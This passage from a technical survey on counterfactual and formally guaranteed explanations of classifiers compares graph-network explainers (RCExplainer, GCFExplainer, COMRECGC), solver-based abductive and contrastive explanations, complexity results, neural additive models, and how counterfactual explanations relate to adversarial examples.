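Bajaj and colleagues compared RCExplainer with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer, SubgraphX and CF-GNNExplainer on whole-graph predictions for BA-2motifs and two sets of molecules, Mutagenicity and NCI1. They compared only explanations that left the same share of edges in place. RCExplainer had the highest fidelity on all three datasets at every explanation size, and CF-GNNExplainer was the best of the other published methods. They measured fidelity only on graphs with a positive label, such as mutagenic molecules, so the results provide little evidence about the default class, where a counterfactual set may not exist.

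On Mutagenicity, an explanation took the following time per molecule:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| RCExplainer | 0.01 |
| PGExplainer | 0.01 |
| GNNExplainer | 1.2 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 4.6 |
| PGM-Explainer | 13.1 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 |

RCExplainer and PGExplainer are fast because both train a network in advance, and these times leave out the training.

To see whether the boundaries help, Bajaj and colleagues trained the same edge network without them. This version was trained directly to raise the GNN's confidence on the kept edges and lower it on the rest. Its fidelity was clearly lower, which is surprising because fidelity also measures confidence. The shape of its loss may partly explain this. The removal term is −η/log p, where p is the confidence after the kept edges are removed and η is a fixed weight. This term falls from 9.5η to 1.4η as p drops from 0.9 to 0.5, but only to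 0.4η as p drops further to 0.1, so lowering confidence beyond 0.5 reduces the loss little. Keeping RCExplainer's loss but giving each graph its own boundary would isolate the benefit of sharing.

They also explained predictions about single nodes in four artificial datasets where the pattern that determines the class is known. If we pick one edge from the pattern and one from outside it, RCExplainer gives the pattern's edge the higher weight at least 99% of the time, compared with 91% to 99% for PGExplainer. However, λ was 0.85 in these tests, so RCExplainer's network was trained mainly to preserve predictions. The result is good evidence that RCExplainer finds the right pattern, but not that removing its explanations changes the predicted class.

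### Why crossing a boundary may not change the class

L_opp depends on which side of a boundary the remainder is on, not on the class the GNN predicts for it. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the GNN predicts "yes" when the larger one exceeds 0.5. For a graph at (1, 0.2), only the first number affects the score, so the sampled boundary is where the first number equals 0.5. If removal moves the graph to (0.2, 0.9), it crosses this boundary, but the prediction is still "yes" because the second number now exceeds 0.5. Non-convexity can therefore make the removal test fail here too, although the method was meant to overcome that problem.

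The problem disappears if there are only two classes and a single linear layer follows the embedding. Every graph then gives the same boundary, and crossing it always changes the class. But then there is nothing to choose greedily, and the decision regions are just the two sides of that flat boundary.

Sampling only some of the boundaries can also leave graphs of another class in a region, so L_same can be low even when the kept edges don't preserve the prediction. On an artificial dataset with eight classes, fidelity improved as Bajaj and colleagues increased the sample from 10 boundaries to 50, where it levelled off. This suggests 50 boundaries were enough for fidelity, but not that each region contained only one class.

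Even a perfect region in embedding space doesn't identify the edges to remove. The network scores each edge from its two end nodes, independently of which other edges are selected. Scoring edges this way can help when evidence is duplicated. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for a mutagenic prediction, removing one bond at a time may show no effect, but a network trained on molecules with a single nitro group may give both groups a high score. In one of the paper's examples, RCExplainer selects both groups. However, it can't detect when one structure is a backup for a different one.

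Later comparisons counted how often the predicted class changed, and the results were much less impressive. In GNNX-BENCH, for example, RCExplainer had high failure rates. Kosan and colleagues describe their GNNs as having one layer after the embedding, and the datasets have two classes. If that layer is linear, missing decision boundaries can't explain the failures. The likelier causes are the edge network, the rounding of its mask, or graphs with no counterfactual set of edges.

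Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, also reran RCExplainer. It changed the predicted class for 59% of graphs in one set of molecules (BZR_MD), 27% in another (MUTAG), 7% and 4% in two sets of images converted to graphs, and almost none in the AIDS dataset. A version of GNNExplainer adapted to look for counterfactuals succeeded more often on every dataset except AIDS, but made larger changes to the graphs. These methods were explaining a GNN that Zheng and colleagues had trained as part of their own explainer, so success rates may differ for an ordinary GNN.

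Even when RCExplainer succeeds, it may remove too little to be informative. Kosan and colleagues showed several chemists explanations of a mutagenic molecule. RCExplainer removed one bond and CF² removed three, but the chemists preferred CF²'s explanation because it removed the whole nitro group.

### Explaining many graphs at once

RCExplainer learns from many graphs but still gives a separate explanation for each. A chemist with thousands of mutagenic molecules may prefer a few explanations that cover most of them. Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2022), in *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, look for a small set of graphs in the desired class, such as "not mutagenic", that are close to as many graphs in the undesired class as possible. They define the distance between two graphs as

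(edits needed to turn one into the other) / (nodes and edges in both graphs together),

where an edit adds or removes a node or an edge, or changes a node's label. A graph counts as covered if it is within 0.1 of a member of the set. An average Mutagenicity molecule has about 30 atoms and 31 bonds, so this allows about 12 edits, which can make a very different molecule.

GCFExplainer searches by moving from graph to graph, one edit at a time. It favours graphs that the GNN is likely to put in the desired class, that are close to many inputs, and that the search has already visited often. Occasionally it jumps back to an input graph, usually one that few candidates cover so far. After 50,000 steps, it selects ten of the most visited candidates, each time adding the one that covers the most new inputs. These ten cover at least 63% as many inputs as the best possible set of ten from the same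 candidates.

Fournier and Medya (2025), in *COMRECGC*, object that a single target graph can require different edits for each input it covers, so they look for shared edits instead. Their search follows five graphs at once, and when it edits one, it applies the most similar available edit to each of the others. In one example, the shared edit is the removal of a nitro group, which makes the GNN classify two different molecules as non-mutagenic.

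The table shows the percentage of undesired graphs that ten explanations cover. For RCExplainer and CF², Huang and colleagues generated a counterfactual for each graph and selected the best ten.

| Dataset | Real graphs of the desired class | RCExplainer | CF² | GCFExplainer | COMRECGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 27.9% | 26.1% |
| Mutagenicity | 29.0% | 32.0% | 30.4% | 37.1% | 39.4% |
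| AIDS | 0.4% | 9.0% | 3.4% | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Proteins | 8.5% | 8.7% | 3.8% | 10.9% | 18.0% |

On every dataset except AIDS, RCExplainer's counterfactuals cover about as many graphs as real examples from the dataset do. RCExplainer only removes edges, as *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) notes, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. COMRECGC's lead on Proteins may not be real, because Fournier and Medya say they used a looser distance limit of 0.15 for that dataset, while the figures for the other methods match those Huang and colleagues obtained with 0.1. Both global methods leave most graphs uncovered.

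GCFExplainer also took less time than RCExplainer to generate counterfactuals on three of the four datasets. Nearly all of RCExplainer's time probably goes to training, because at 0.01 seconds per graph it could explain all 4,308 Mutagenicity molecules in 43 seconds.

Shared edits are easier to define when all the graphs have the same nodes. *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks* (Abrate and Bonchi, 2021) studies networks in which each node is the same brain region in every person, so removing a particular link means the same thing for everyone. Atoms in different molecules don't correspond in this way, so COMRECGC treats two edits as the same if they change the graphs' embeddings by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction.

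Zheng and colleagues' method, GCSGNN, edits the embeddings directly. It trains a few edits together with the GNN, and each edit overwrites a small number of values in the embedding. A decoder turns the edited embedding back into a graph, and the edit succeeds only if the GNN puts that graph in the desired class. The edits succeeded for 80% of the graphs in AIDS, 94% in BZR_MD and almost 100% in MUTAG.

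These figures can't be compared with those in the table, because GCSGNN doesn't limit distance. On MUTAG, its changes were about 1.6 times as large as RCExplainer's by the paper's measure. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls for more standardised benchmarks, and a shared definition of coverage would be a good start. GCSGNN also can't explain a GNN that is already in use, because it has to train its own. Coverage fell sharply when Zheng and colleagues trained the edits after the GNN instead of together with it.

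### Whether noise changes the explanation

To test RCExplainer's second aim, Bajaj and colleagues randomly altered node features and added or deleted some edges without changing the GNN's prediction. They took the eight highest-scoring edges from the original explanation and measured how reliably these still outranked other edges in the noisy graph. RCExplainer did best on all three datasets, although PGExplainer was about as good on Mutagenicity, where many molecules share structures such as carbon rings. GNNExplainer's explanations varied from run to run even without noise.

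Stability is valuable only if the explanations are also correct. An explainer that always selected carbon-nitrogen bonds would be very stable, whatever the GNN had learned.

Kosan and colleagues also found RCExplainer among the most stable methods. When they trained it with different random seeds and asked for ten edges, 70% to 97% of the edges selected in either run appeared in both, compared with 18% to 80% for GNNExplainer. But they had turned off the removal term for this test, so the result applies only to RCExplainer's factual explanations. They also found that methods which train one network for all graphs are less affected by added edges than methods which optimise each graph separately. PGExplainer is one of these shared-network methods and uses no decision regions, so much of RCExplainer's stability may come from the shared training.

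For counterfactual explanations, they compared the graphs left after removal, and on Mutagenicity the overlap between seeds was 96% to 98%. This overlap can be high even when the runs disagree about what to remove. If two runs each delete a different bond from a molecule with 31 bonds, the remaining graphs share 29 of the 31, an overlap of 94%. With one deletion per molecule, an average of 96% to 98% would mean that the two runs chose different bonds for roughly one third to two thirds of the molecules.

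Noise in the node features was a bigger problem. On Mutag, RCExplainer changed the class of 60% of the test molecules without noise. When Kosan and colleagues altered the features of 10% of the atoms, it changed the class of none, and when they altered 20%, it changed the class of a quarter. These rates are rough because Mutag's test set has only about 19 molecules. On the much larger Mutagenicity dataset, the success rate fell only from 60% to between 48% and 57%.

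Comparing the edits is a stricter test than comparing the resulting graphs. Villia and colleagues compared the edits made before and after changing about 4% of each graph, usually a single edge or node. The overlap was between 30% and 83% for CF², depending on the dataset, and below 7% for RSGG-CE, which learns how likely each edge is to exist. It was between 90% and 98% for GCFExplainer, probably because that method chooses from the same small set of target graphs before and after the change. Villia and colleagues didn't test RCExplainer.

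All these tests use random noise, so a stable result doesn't rule out a small change that would overturn the explanation. In *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) require a guarantee instead. Their explanation must be both sufficient and counterfactual, and must remain so after any change that adds or deletes up to a fixed number of edges. They prove that checking and finding such explanations is feasible in some cases but co-NP-hard in others, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every input.

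## Finding explanations with a solver that guarantees the change

The methods described so far run the network on altered inputs. They can find a set of inputs that changes the prediction, but they must try every set to show that none does. A solver can prove statements about inputs without running the network on them. It treats the trained network as a system of equations and inequalities, and either finds an input that satisfies them or proves that none exists.

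Researchers who use solvers usually *free* an input, letting it take any value in its range, instead of replacing it with one fixed removal value.

### Freeing inputs instead of removing them

As before, let x be the original input and c its class, and let z be any other input the classifier C accepts. Then:

- S **guarantees** the prediction if C(z) = c for *every* z that agrees with x on all of S. An irreducible set of this kind is an **abductive explanation** (AXp).
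- Freeing S **can change** the prediction if C(z) ≠ c for *some* z that agrees with x everywhere outside S. An irreducible set of this kind is a **contrastive explanation** (CXp).

Freeing S can therefore change the prediction exactly when the rest of the input doesn't guarantee it.

An AXp therefore meets a stricter standard than a sufficient set, while a CXp meets a looser one than a counterfactual set.

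Unlike removal, freeing is also monotonic, meaning that freeing more inputs never rules out a change that was already possible. In the fraud detector described earlier, removing the foreign location cleared the payment, but removing the trip report as well brought the flag back. If we free both, we can still clear the payment by changing the location and leaving the trip report as it was.

One pass through the inputs is enough to find a CXp. We start with every input free. For each input in turn, we use the solver to check whether the prediction could still change if we fixed that input at its original value. If it could, we fix the input permanently. Otherwise, we leave it free. The inputs that are free at the end form an irreducible set, because fixing any of them would have made a change impossible, and fixing more inputs later can't make a change possible again.

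The model that outputs whether the number of active inputs is odd or even was tested with three active inputs. The quick removal check wrongly suggested that all three were needed, while the solver pass correctly ended with a single free input.

A similar pass finds an AXp. We start with every input fixed and go through them one at a time, freeing an input if the others still fixed guarantee the prediction. With n inputs, either pass takes n solver calls. The order in which we test the inputs determines which irreducible set we get, and that set may not be the smallest.

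### When freeing an explanation can change the prediction

Every AXp shares at least one input with every CXp. This is true in any classifier, because an AXp guarantees the prediction whatever values the other inputs take. For sufficient and counterfactual sets, it is true only in a monotonic classifier.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the stronger result that the AXps of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. So if we know all the explanations of one kind, we can work out all those of the other kind without running the network again.

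We can now say exactly when an explanation that guarantees a prediction can be freed without any risk of changing it. Suppose we free an AXp, which leaves all the other inputs fixed. The prediction is safe only if those other inputs guarantee it, and they do so only if they contain an AXp of their own. So, for any classifier that doesn't give every input the same class:

**Freeing an AXp can change the prediction if and only if no other AXp is disjoint from it.**

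The table applies this to four small examples in which every input is 0 or 1.

| Rule for class 1 | Input | AXps | CXps | Can freeing an AXp change the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | (1, 1) | {x₁}, {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} | no |
| (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ | (1, 0, 0) | {x₂, x₃} | {x₂}, {x₃} | yes |
| (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ | (1, 1, 1) | {x₁, x₂}, {x₃} | {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} | no |
| at least two of x₁, x₂, x₃ | (1, 1, 1) | every pair | every pair | yes |

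In the first row, either input alone guarantees class 1, so if one is freed, the other still guarantees it. The second row is the earlier example from Ignatiev and colleagues. Fixing x₂ and x₃ at 0 guarantees class 0 whatever x₁ is. This is the only AXp, so freeing its inputs can change the class. The third row applies the same rule to a different input, which has two separate reasons for its class. The last row has three AXps, but any two of them share an input.

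The spam filter that needs k suspicious words also fits. If an email contains n such words, its AXps are all the sets of k suspicious words, and any two of these sets overlap if k is more than half of n, which is the same condition the removal test gave.

This condition depends on whether the input contains two separate sets of evidence that each settle the prediction, not on whether the model is non-convex. A linear model can have two such sets, and a highly non-convex model may have none.

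If an AXp has a disjoint partner, removing the AXp leaves the prediction unchanged whatever possible values replace its inputs, so trying other baselines won't help. If it has no such partner, some replacement values would change the class, but the chosen ones may not be among them, as in the second row of the table, where the baseline is zero.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that an input belongs to some AXp if and only if it belongs to some CXp. For example, in the earlier rule A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, with inputs of 0 or 1, A₃ belongs to no AXp and no CXp.

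### Encoding a network for a solver

A solver for mixed-integer linear programs accepts linear equations and inequalities, some of whose variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU isn't linear, but a switch that is either 0 or 1 can represent its two states. Let t be the unit's weighted sum and h its output. The encoding adds a switch a and a second number s:

t = h − s,  0 ≤ h ≤ Ma,  0 ≤ s ≤ M(1 − a),

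where M is a constant at least as large as t can ever be in either direction. If a = 1, then s must be 0, so h equals t. If a = 0, then h must be 0 and t is zero or negative. Either way, h is the output of the ReLU.

To test whether freeing S can change the class, we add equations that fix every input outside S and an inequality that requires another class to score higher. If the solver finds a solution, that solution is an input that changes the class. If it proves that none exists, the fixed inputs guarantee the prediction.

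Each setting of the switches is one of the on/off patterns described earlier. A network with 24 units has about 17 million settings, but the solver rarely has to check them one by one. It calculates how high or low a score could go when only some switches are set, and discards groups of settings that can't contain a solution.

In the two-unit network from earlier, with the score ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) and a threshold of 0.5, the local formula wrongly suggested that removing x₁ would change the class at (1, 0.9). To check this with a solver, we fix x₂ at 0.9 and let x₁ take any value from 0 to 1. The second unit contributes 0.9 and the first can't contribute less than 0, so the solver finds no input with a score of 0.5 or less. Therefore {x₂} is an AXp. If we fix x₁ at 1 instead, the score is always 1, so {x₁} is also an AXp. Because the two AXps are disjoint, freeing either input leaves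 the other AXp fixed, and the class can't change.

These proofs depend on the solver's arithmetic. In the neural network experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, a change counted only if another class won by at least 0.0001, so another class could still win by less despite a guarantee that no change existed. They checked every changed input by running the network on it, but a proof that no change exists cannot be checked so simply.

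### Guaranteeing the new class over a region

A CXp comes with only one set of altered input values known to change the class, called its *witness*. If an applicant makes these changes but another detail also changes, the prediction may not switch to the new class. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore introduce the *conjunctive counterfactual explanation* (CFXp), which has three parts: the inputs to change, their new values, and a *support*, the set of inputs that must keep their original values. The new class is then guaranteed whatever values the remaining inputs take.

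Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find a CXp with the one-pass method, and keep the witness from the last successful solver call.
2. If desired, improve the witness by choosing new values for the inputs in the CXp that make the new class win by as much as possible. This takes one more solver call.
3. Start from the witness with every input fixed. For each input outside the CXp, free it if the inputs still fixed guarantee the new class.
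4. Return the CXp, its new values, and the inputs outside it that are still fixed, which form the support.

Step 3 can skip the inputs in the CXp because none of them can be freed. If one could, we could return it to its original value and keep the new class, so a smaller set of changes would be enough. That is impossible because the CXp is irreducible.

For the rule (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ at (1, 0, 0), suppose step 1 returns {x₂} with the witness (1, 1, 0). Freeing x₁ would allow (0, 1, 0), which has class 0, so x₁ must stay fixed. Freeing x₃ is safe, so the explanation is that setting x₂ to 1 and keeping x₁ at 1 gives class 1, whatever x₃ is. The other CXp, {x₃}, needs no support, because setting x₃ to 1 gives class 1 whatever the other two inputs are.

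The lender's model from earlier shows why step 2 is useful. It approves an applicant if income + 5 × (years in job) − 20 × (missed payments) is at least 50, so it refuses someone with an income of 30, two years in the job and no missed payments, whose score is 40. Raising the income to 40 is just enough, but only if both other inputs stay the same. Raising it to 50 secures approval for any number of years in the job, so only the payment record needs to stay fixed. The better witness gives a wider guarantee but requires a larger change.

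### Results on small networks

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on 21 tabular datasets with between 7 and 60 features. For each dataset, they trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and explained up to 200 of its predictions, for a total of 3,755. The algorithm finished on all of them, in 0.31 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most. The explanations changed a median of one feature, a mean of 2.1 and a maximum of 25.

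They compared it with three methods that return a single altered input: DiCE, Growing Spheres, and the method of Wachter and colleagues. DiCE, as they ran it, tries random changes and then undoes some of them to keep the number small. Growing Spheres samples points at increasing distances from the original. The table shows how often each method returned a valid input of another class and how many features it changed.

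| Method | Valid results | Features changed (mean) | Features changed by the CFXp for the same predictions | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 100% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.4 s |
| Growing Spheres | 98% | 9.8 | 1.9 | 27.6 s |
| Wachter's method | 89% | 20.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 s |

The gap for Wachter's method is large partly because the method minimises the total size of the changes, while the comparison counts the features changed. DiCE tries to change few features, so it is the fairest comparison, and on average it changed about as many as the CFXp. The CFXp changed no more features than DiCE in 80% of cases. On the "promoters" dataset, however, the CFXp changed 6.1 features on average, compared with 4.2 for DiCE. This can happen because a CFXp is irreducible but not always the smallest.

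The solver's advantage is its guarantee, but for these networks the guarantee often covers little. On average, only 17% of the features were free to vary, and 22% of the explanations covered nothing beyond the witness. Improving the witness raised the share of free features to 22% and lowered the share of explanations covering only the witness to 12%. For tree ensembles, which Ignatiev and colleagues also tested, 58% of the features were free. A network's score usually depends at least slightly on every input, whereas a tree ensemble may ignore some inputs altogether.

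The median CFXp in the experiment changes one feature, so at least half of the predictions have a CXp with a single member. Every AXp for such a prediction must contain that member, so no two of its AXps are disjoint, and freeing any of them can change the class. This looks much better than the results of removing factual explanations from graphs, but the test is easier to pass because a freed feature can take the most extreme value in its range and the AXps were large, with about 20 features on average.

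For the tree ensembles, they also computed all the closest inputs with a different class, as Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts of the conditional would require. They measured closeness by the number of features changed. This took more than five minutes for 428 of the 3,755 predictions. In the cases that finished, the median prediction had 19 closest inputs and one had 17,697. Computing a CFXp took about two seconds on average because it requires only one witness, which doesn't have to be among the closest.

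### How hard these problems are

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) work out how hard such questions are to answer for models with two classes and inputs of 0 or 1. "Fast" in the table means the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
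| Can changing at most k inputs change the class? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Does this set guarantee the prediction? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Does some set of at most k inputs guarantee the prediction? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is in NP if we can quickly check a proposed solution, which here means changing the k inputs and running the network once. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most researchers believe that no fast algorithm exists for them. A problem is in coNP if we can quickly check a counterexample that makes the answer "no", such as an input that keeps the original values in the set but has another class. Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder than both. Even checking that a given set of k inputs guarantees the prediction is coNP-complete.

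Barceló and colleagues prove the first result for ReLU networks by starting from *vertex cover*, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Suppose, for example, that each input records whether a certain person is in a room, and the network outputs "yes" if any two people in the room know each other. One layer is enough, with a unit ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) for each pair who know each other. If everyone is present, the smallest change that gives "no" is to remove the smallest group that includes someone from every such pair. Finding that group is the vertex cover problem, so finding the smallest counterfactual set is just as hard in this example.

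A fixed baseline makes it easier to find sets that preserve a prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that finding the smallest sufficient set for a ReLU network is NP-complete with a fixed baseline and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the other inputs can vary. They also show that even finding a set close to the smallest size is hard in both cases.

Checking a single input can be much easier. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, call an input necessary if it belongs to every AXp. They prove that an input is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction, so the word "necessary" is accurate in this setting. To check whether an input is necessary, we run the model once for each value the input can take, which is quick even for a large network if there are few values. A continuous input has too many values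 to try, so a neural network would need a solver call instead.

These results describe the worst case, and solvers often do much better. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that the best mixed-integer solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s because both algorithms and hardware have improved.

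The duality between AXps and CXps also helps with the hardest problem in the table. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that the smallest hitting set of all the contrastive examples is a smallest explanation that guarantees the prediction, and that computing it this way is often faster than a direct search. We can start with only some of the contrastive examples, find the smallest set that hits them, and test whether it guarantees the prediction. If it does, no smaller set can. Otherwise, the solver returns a new contrastive example, which we add to the others before repeating the search.

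AXps can be too large to be useful, because they must hold for every combination of the other values, however unlikely. A common remedy is to require only that the prediction stay the same with a certain probability when the other inputs vary at random, but this loses monotonicity again. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 1, and the input is (1, 1). With both inputs random, the probability of "yes" is 0.75. Fixing x₁ at 1 lowers it to 0.5, and fixing both raises it to 1. If we require a probability of 0.7, the empty set passes but {x₁} fails, so a single pass of deletions is no longer reliable. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026, *Unifying Formal Explanations*) note that finding even an irreducible set of this kind is NP-hard for decision trees. They prove that monotonicity returns if we average the probability over all inputs, but the result then explains the model as a whole rather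 than one prediction.

### How far solvers scale on images

Image networks have far more inputs and units than the tabular networks above. Researchers usually apply tools for verifying neural networks and let each pixel vary only within a small range around its original value. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that computing one such explanation took about 45 minutes for a handwritten digit from MNIST with a small convolutional network. For a colour photograph from CIFAR-10 with a larger network, it took more than 7 hours, even though each solver call was limited to 60 seconds.

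That paper also proposes a looser definition, under which an explanation only has to be optimal relative to what a particular verifier can prove. These explanations were much faster to compute and less than 3% larger. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the standard method by working with simplified versions of the network and refining them where necessary. This cut computation time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on photographs of traffic signs.

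The small ranges limit what we can learn about removal from these explanations. In the test that took more than 7 hours, each pixel value could change by about 6% of its full range. A proof that the other pixels can't change the class within that range doesn't show whether blacking them out would change it. Allowing the full range would make the question much more relevant to removal but harder to answer, because more of the network's units could switch on or off.

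### What neural additive models gain

Another approach is to design the network so that the proofs are easy. A *neural additive model* gives each input its own small network and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₙ(xₙ).

Each fᵢ can be any curve, but the effect of changing one input never depends on the others. Suppose the model predicts "yes" when the score is at least 0, and the original score is 2.2. For each input, a verifier finds the most that changing it could lower the score:

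| Input | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.5 |
| x₂ | 2.0 |
| x₃ | 1.5 |
| x₄ | 0.5 |

A set guarantees the prediction if the falls of all the inputs outside it add up to no more than 2.2. We can free x₃ and x₄, whose falls add up to 2.0, so {x₁, x₂} is the smallest set that guarantees the prediction. If a pass of deletions freed x₂ first, it could free nothing else and would end with three inputs. The same list also gives the smallest CXp if we start from the largest fall. Here the smallest CXp is {x₁}, because its fall of 2.5 is enough on its own to make the score negative.

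*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) uses this ordering to find the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee a prediction when each input can vary within a limited range. The method only needs to estimate the falls accurately enough to sort the inputs. A binary search finds where to cut the sorted list, so the number of calls on the whole model grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

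On a breast cancer dataset, their explanations had 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds to compute. The standard pass of deletions gave about 16 features and took more than 10 minutes. On FICO HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, their explanations were also smaller, with 5.6 features compared with 9.5 for the better of two deletion orders. But they took longer to compute, at 318 seconds instead of 250.

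They also tested a cheaper method that replaces each proof with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced values. It took a few seconds, but only 31% of its explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on FICO HELOC guaranteed the prediction. Most failed because changing several features together, or using a value between the samples, could still change the class. This is strong evidence that sampling can't replace the proofs, even for a model this simple.

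An additive model can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) add small networks that each take a few inputs together. They prove that this makes it Σ₂ᵖ-hard again to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a prediction, even if there is a fixed limit on how many inputs each small network takes.

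The problem stays manageable if the interactions form small separate groups. The method of Refaeli and colleagues treats each group as one unit and calculates how far the score could fall for every choice of freed inputs in that group. A solver then finds the best combination across groups. On all nine datasets tested, the method's sets were smaller on average than those from two versions of the standard deletion pass, and on seven it was also faster. On FICO HELOC, its sets contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the two deletion passes, and took about 12 minutes to compute instead of about 50.

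## Judging whether a changed prediction explains the original one

Proof that changing certain inputs can change a prediction doesn't show that those inputs help explain the original prediction. An attacker can make an image classifier label a turtle as a rifle by altering the image in ways that people hardly notice. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*. We learn little from the altered pixels about how the classifier recognised the turtle in the original image.

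### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Wachter and colleagues search for the nearest input of another class, which is the same optimisation problem that many adversarial attacks solve. They described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent but argue that they differ in what the inputs mean. People can't interpret a list of new pixel values the way an applicant can understand "a higher income".

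Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees and proposes two differences between them. The main one is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A digit classifier that is always right therefore has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals. For an image of a 3, one counterfactual is the nearest image that the classifier labels 9, which really is a 9.

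A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Suppose a higher income alone would get a loan approved, but the explanation also changes the applicant's gender. The applicant might wrongly conclude that gender mattered. When the explanation removes parts of the input, requiring an irreducible set prevents unnecessary removals.

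Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared what the algorithms produce. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b with the class boundary at zero, an attack called DeepFool changes the input by

−f(x)w / ‖w‖²,

which is the shortest way to the boundary. The method of Wachter and colleagues changes it by −f(x)w / (λ + ‖w‖²), where λ is the weight given to distance. If w = (3, 4) and the score is −5, DeepFool adds (0.6, 0.8), and so does the other method as λ approaches zero. (The paper names a positive λ for which the two agree exactly, but its own formula gives exact agreement only at zero.)

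They also ran explanation methods and attacks on neural networks that predict income and bail decisions, and compared how the two kinds of algorithm ranked the changes to each feature. When an explanation method and an attack worked in the same way, for example by following gradients, the average correlation between their rankings was between 0.92 and 1.00, where 1 means identical rankings. When they worked in different ways, it was between 0.63 and 0.74.

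This doesn't refute Freiesleben, because Pawelczyk and colleagues didn't check whether the altered inputs were misclassified. The same algorithm can produce a real 9 with one model and a meaningless pattern with another. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) supports this view. In its experiments, the choice of model and distance measure often mattered more than whether the algorithm was designed for explanation or attack, and accurate, robust models gave less adversarial results. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) report that using counterfactuals during training makes a model's explanations more plausible and the model harder to attack.

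### Accidental changes of class after removal

Removing inputs allows far fewer changes than an adversarial attack, which can alter every pixel slightly. But a search can still find a set of inputs whose removal changes the class for reasons unrelated to the original prediction, for instance because the altered image differs from the images the network was trained on.

Suppose we divide an image into 50 segments, which gives 19,600 sets of three. If removing a set changes the class for no meaningful reason once in 1,000 times, about 20 sets will pass the removal test by accident, and a thorough search will find one. Comparing that set with random sets won't expose the problem, because only 0.1% of random sets change the class. Repeating the test with a different fill is more useful, because if accidents under the two fills are independent, there is only about a 2% chance that any of the 20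 sets will pass again.

A removal can explain the original prediction even if the new prediction is wrong. When Martens and Provost removed six words from an adult web page, the new class was wrong because the page still came from an adult site, but the change showed that the classifier had relied on those words. A molecule that has lost a bond may not be able to exist, in which case it has no true class. Whether the new class is correct matters for judging the model, but we can judge the explanation by checking whether the same inputs matter in other examples. If removing a nitro group changes the class of one molecule, it should usually do so for similar molecules with a single nitro group.

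### Choosing among several valid explanations

Suppose a lender's model adds up risk points and rejects anyone with 9 or more. One applicant has 12. Removing an input means replacing it with a typical value that adds no points.

| Input | Points | Months needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 36 |
| Recent change of address | 2 | 12 |
| Short time in job | 2 | 12 |
| High card balance | 3 | 4 |
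| Recent credit application | 1 | 6 |

Removing any set worth at least four points gets the loan approved. Five of these sets are irreducible: {age}, {address, job}, {balance, credit application}, {address, balance} and {job, balance}. The first three share no inputs, so an applicant who sees only one of them learns nothing about the inputs in the other two.

The best choice depends on the purpose:

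- The *smallest* set is {age}. It would interest an auditor, but the applicant can't act on it for three years.
- The *cheapest* set is {balance, credit application}, which takes six months if the applicant works on both at once.
- The *most plausible* set may be {address, job}, if people who have lived somewhere for years have usually kept their jobs too. The altered application would then look like many real ones.
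- A *varied list* gives all three.

To build a varied list, we can repeat the search, each time keeping in place every input that belongs to a set already found. The result depends on the order in which the sets are found. If the search found {age} and then {address, balance}, the two remaining inputs would be worth only three points together, too few to change the prediction, so the list would end there.

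*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) points out that a model's designer may misjudge how much effort a change takes another person. It argues for estimating this effort separately for each person, drawing on a two-day study of 41 people in realistic credit scenarios.

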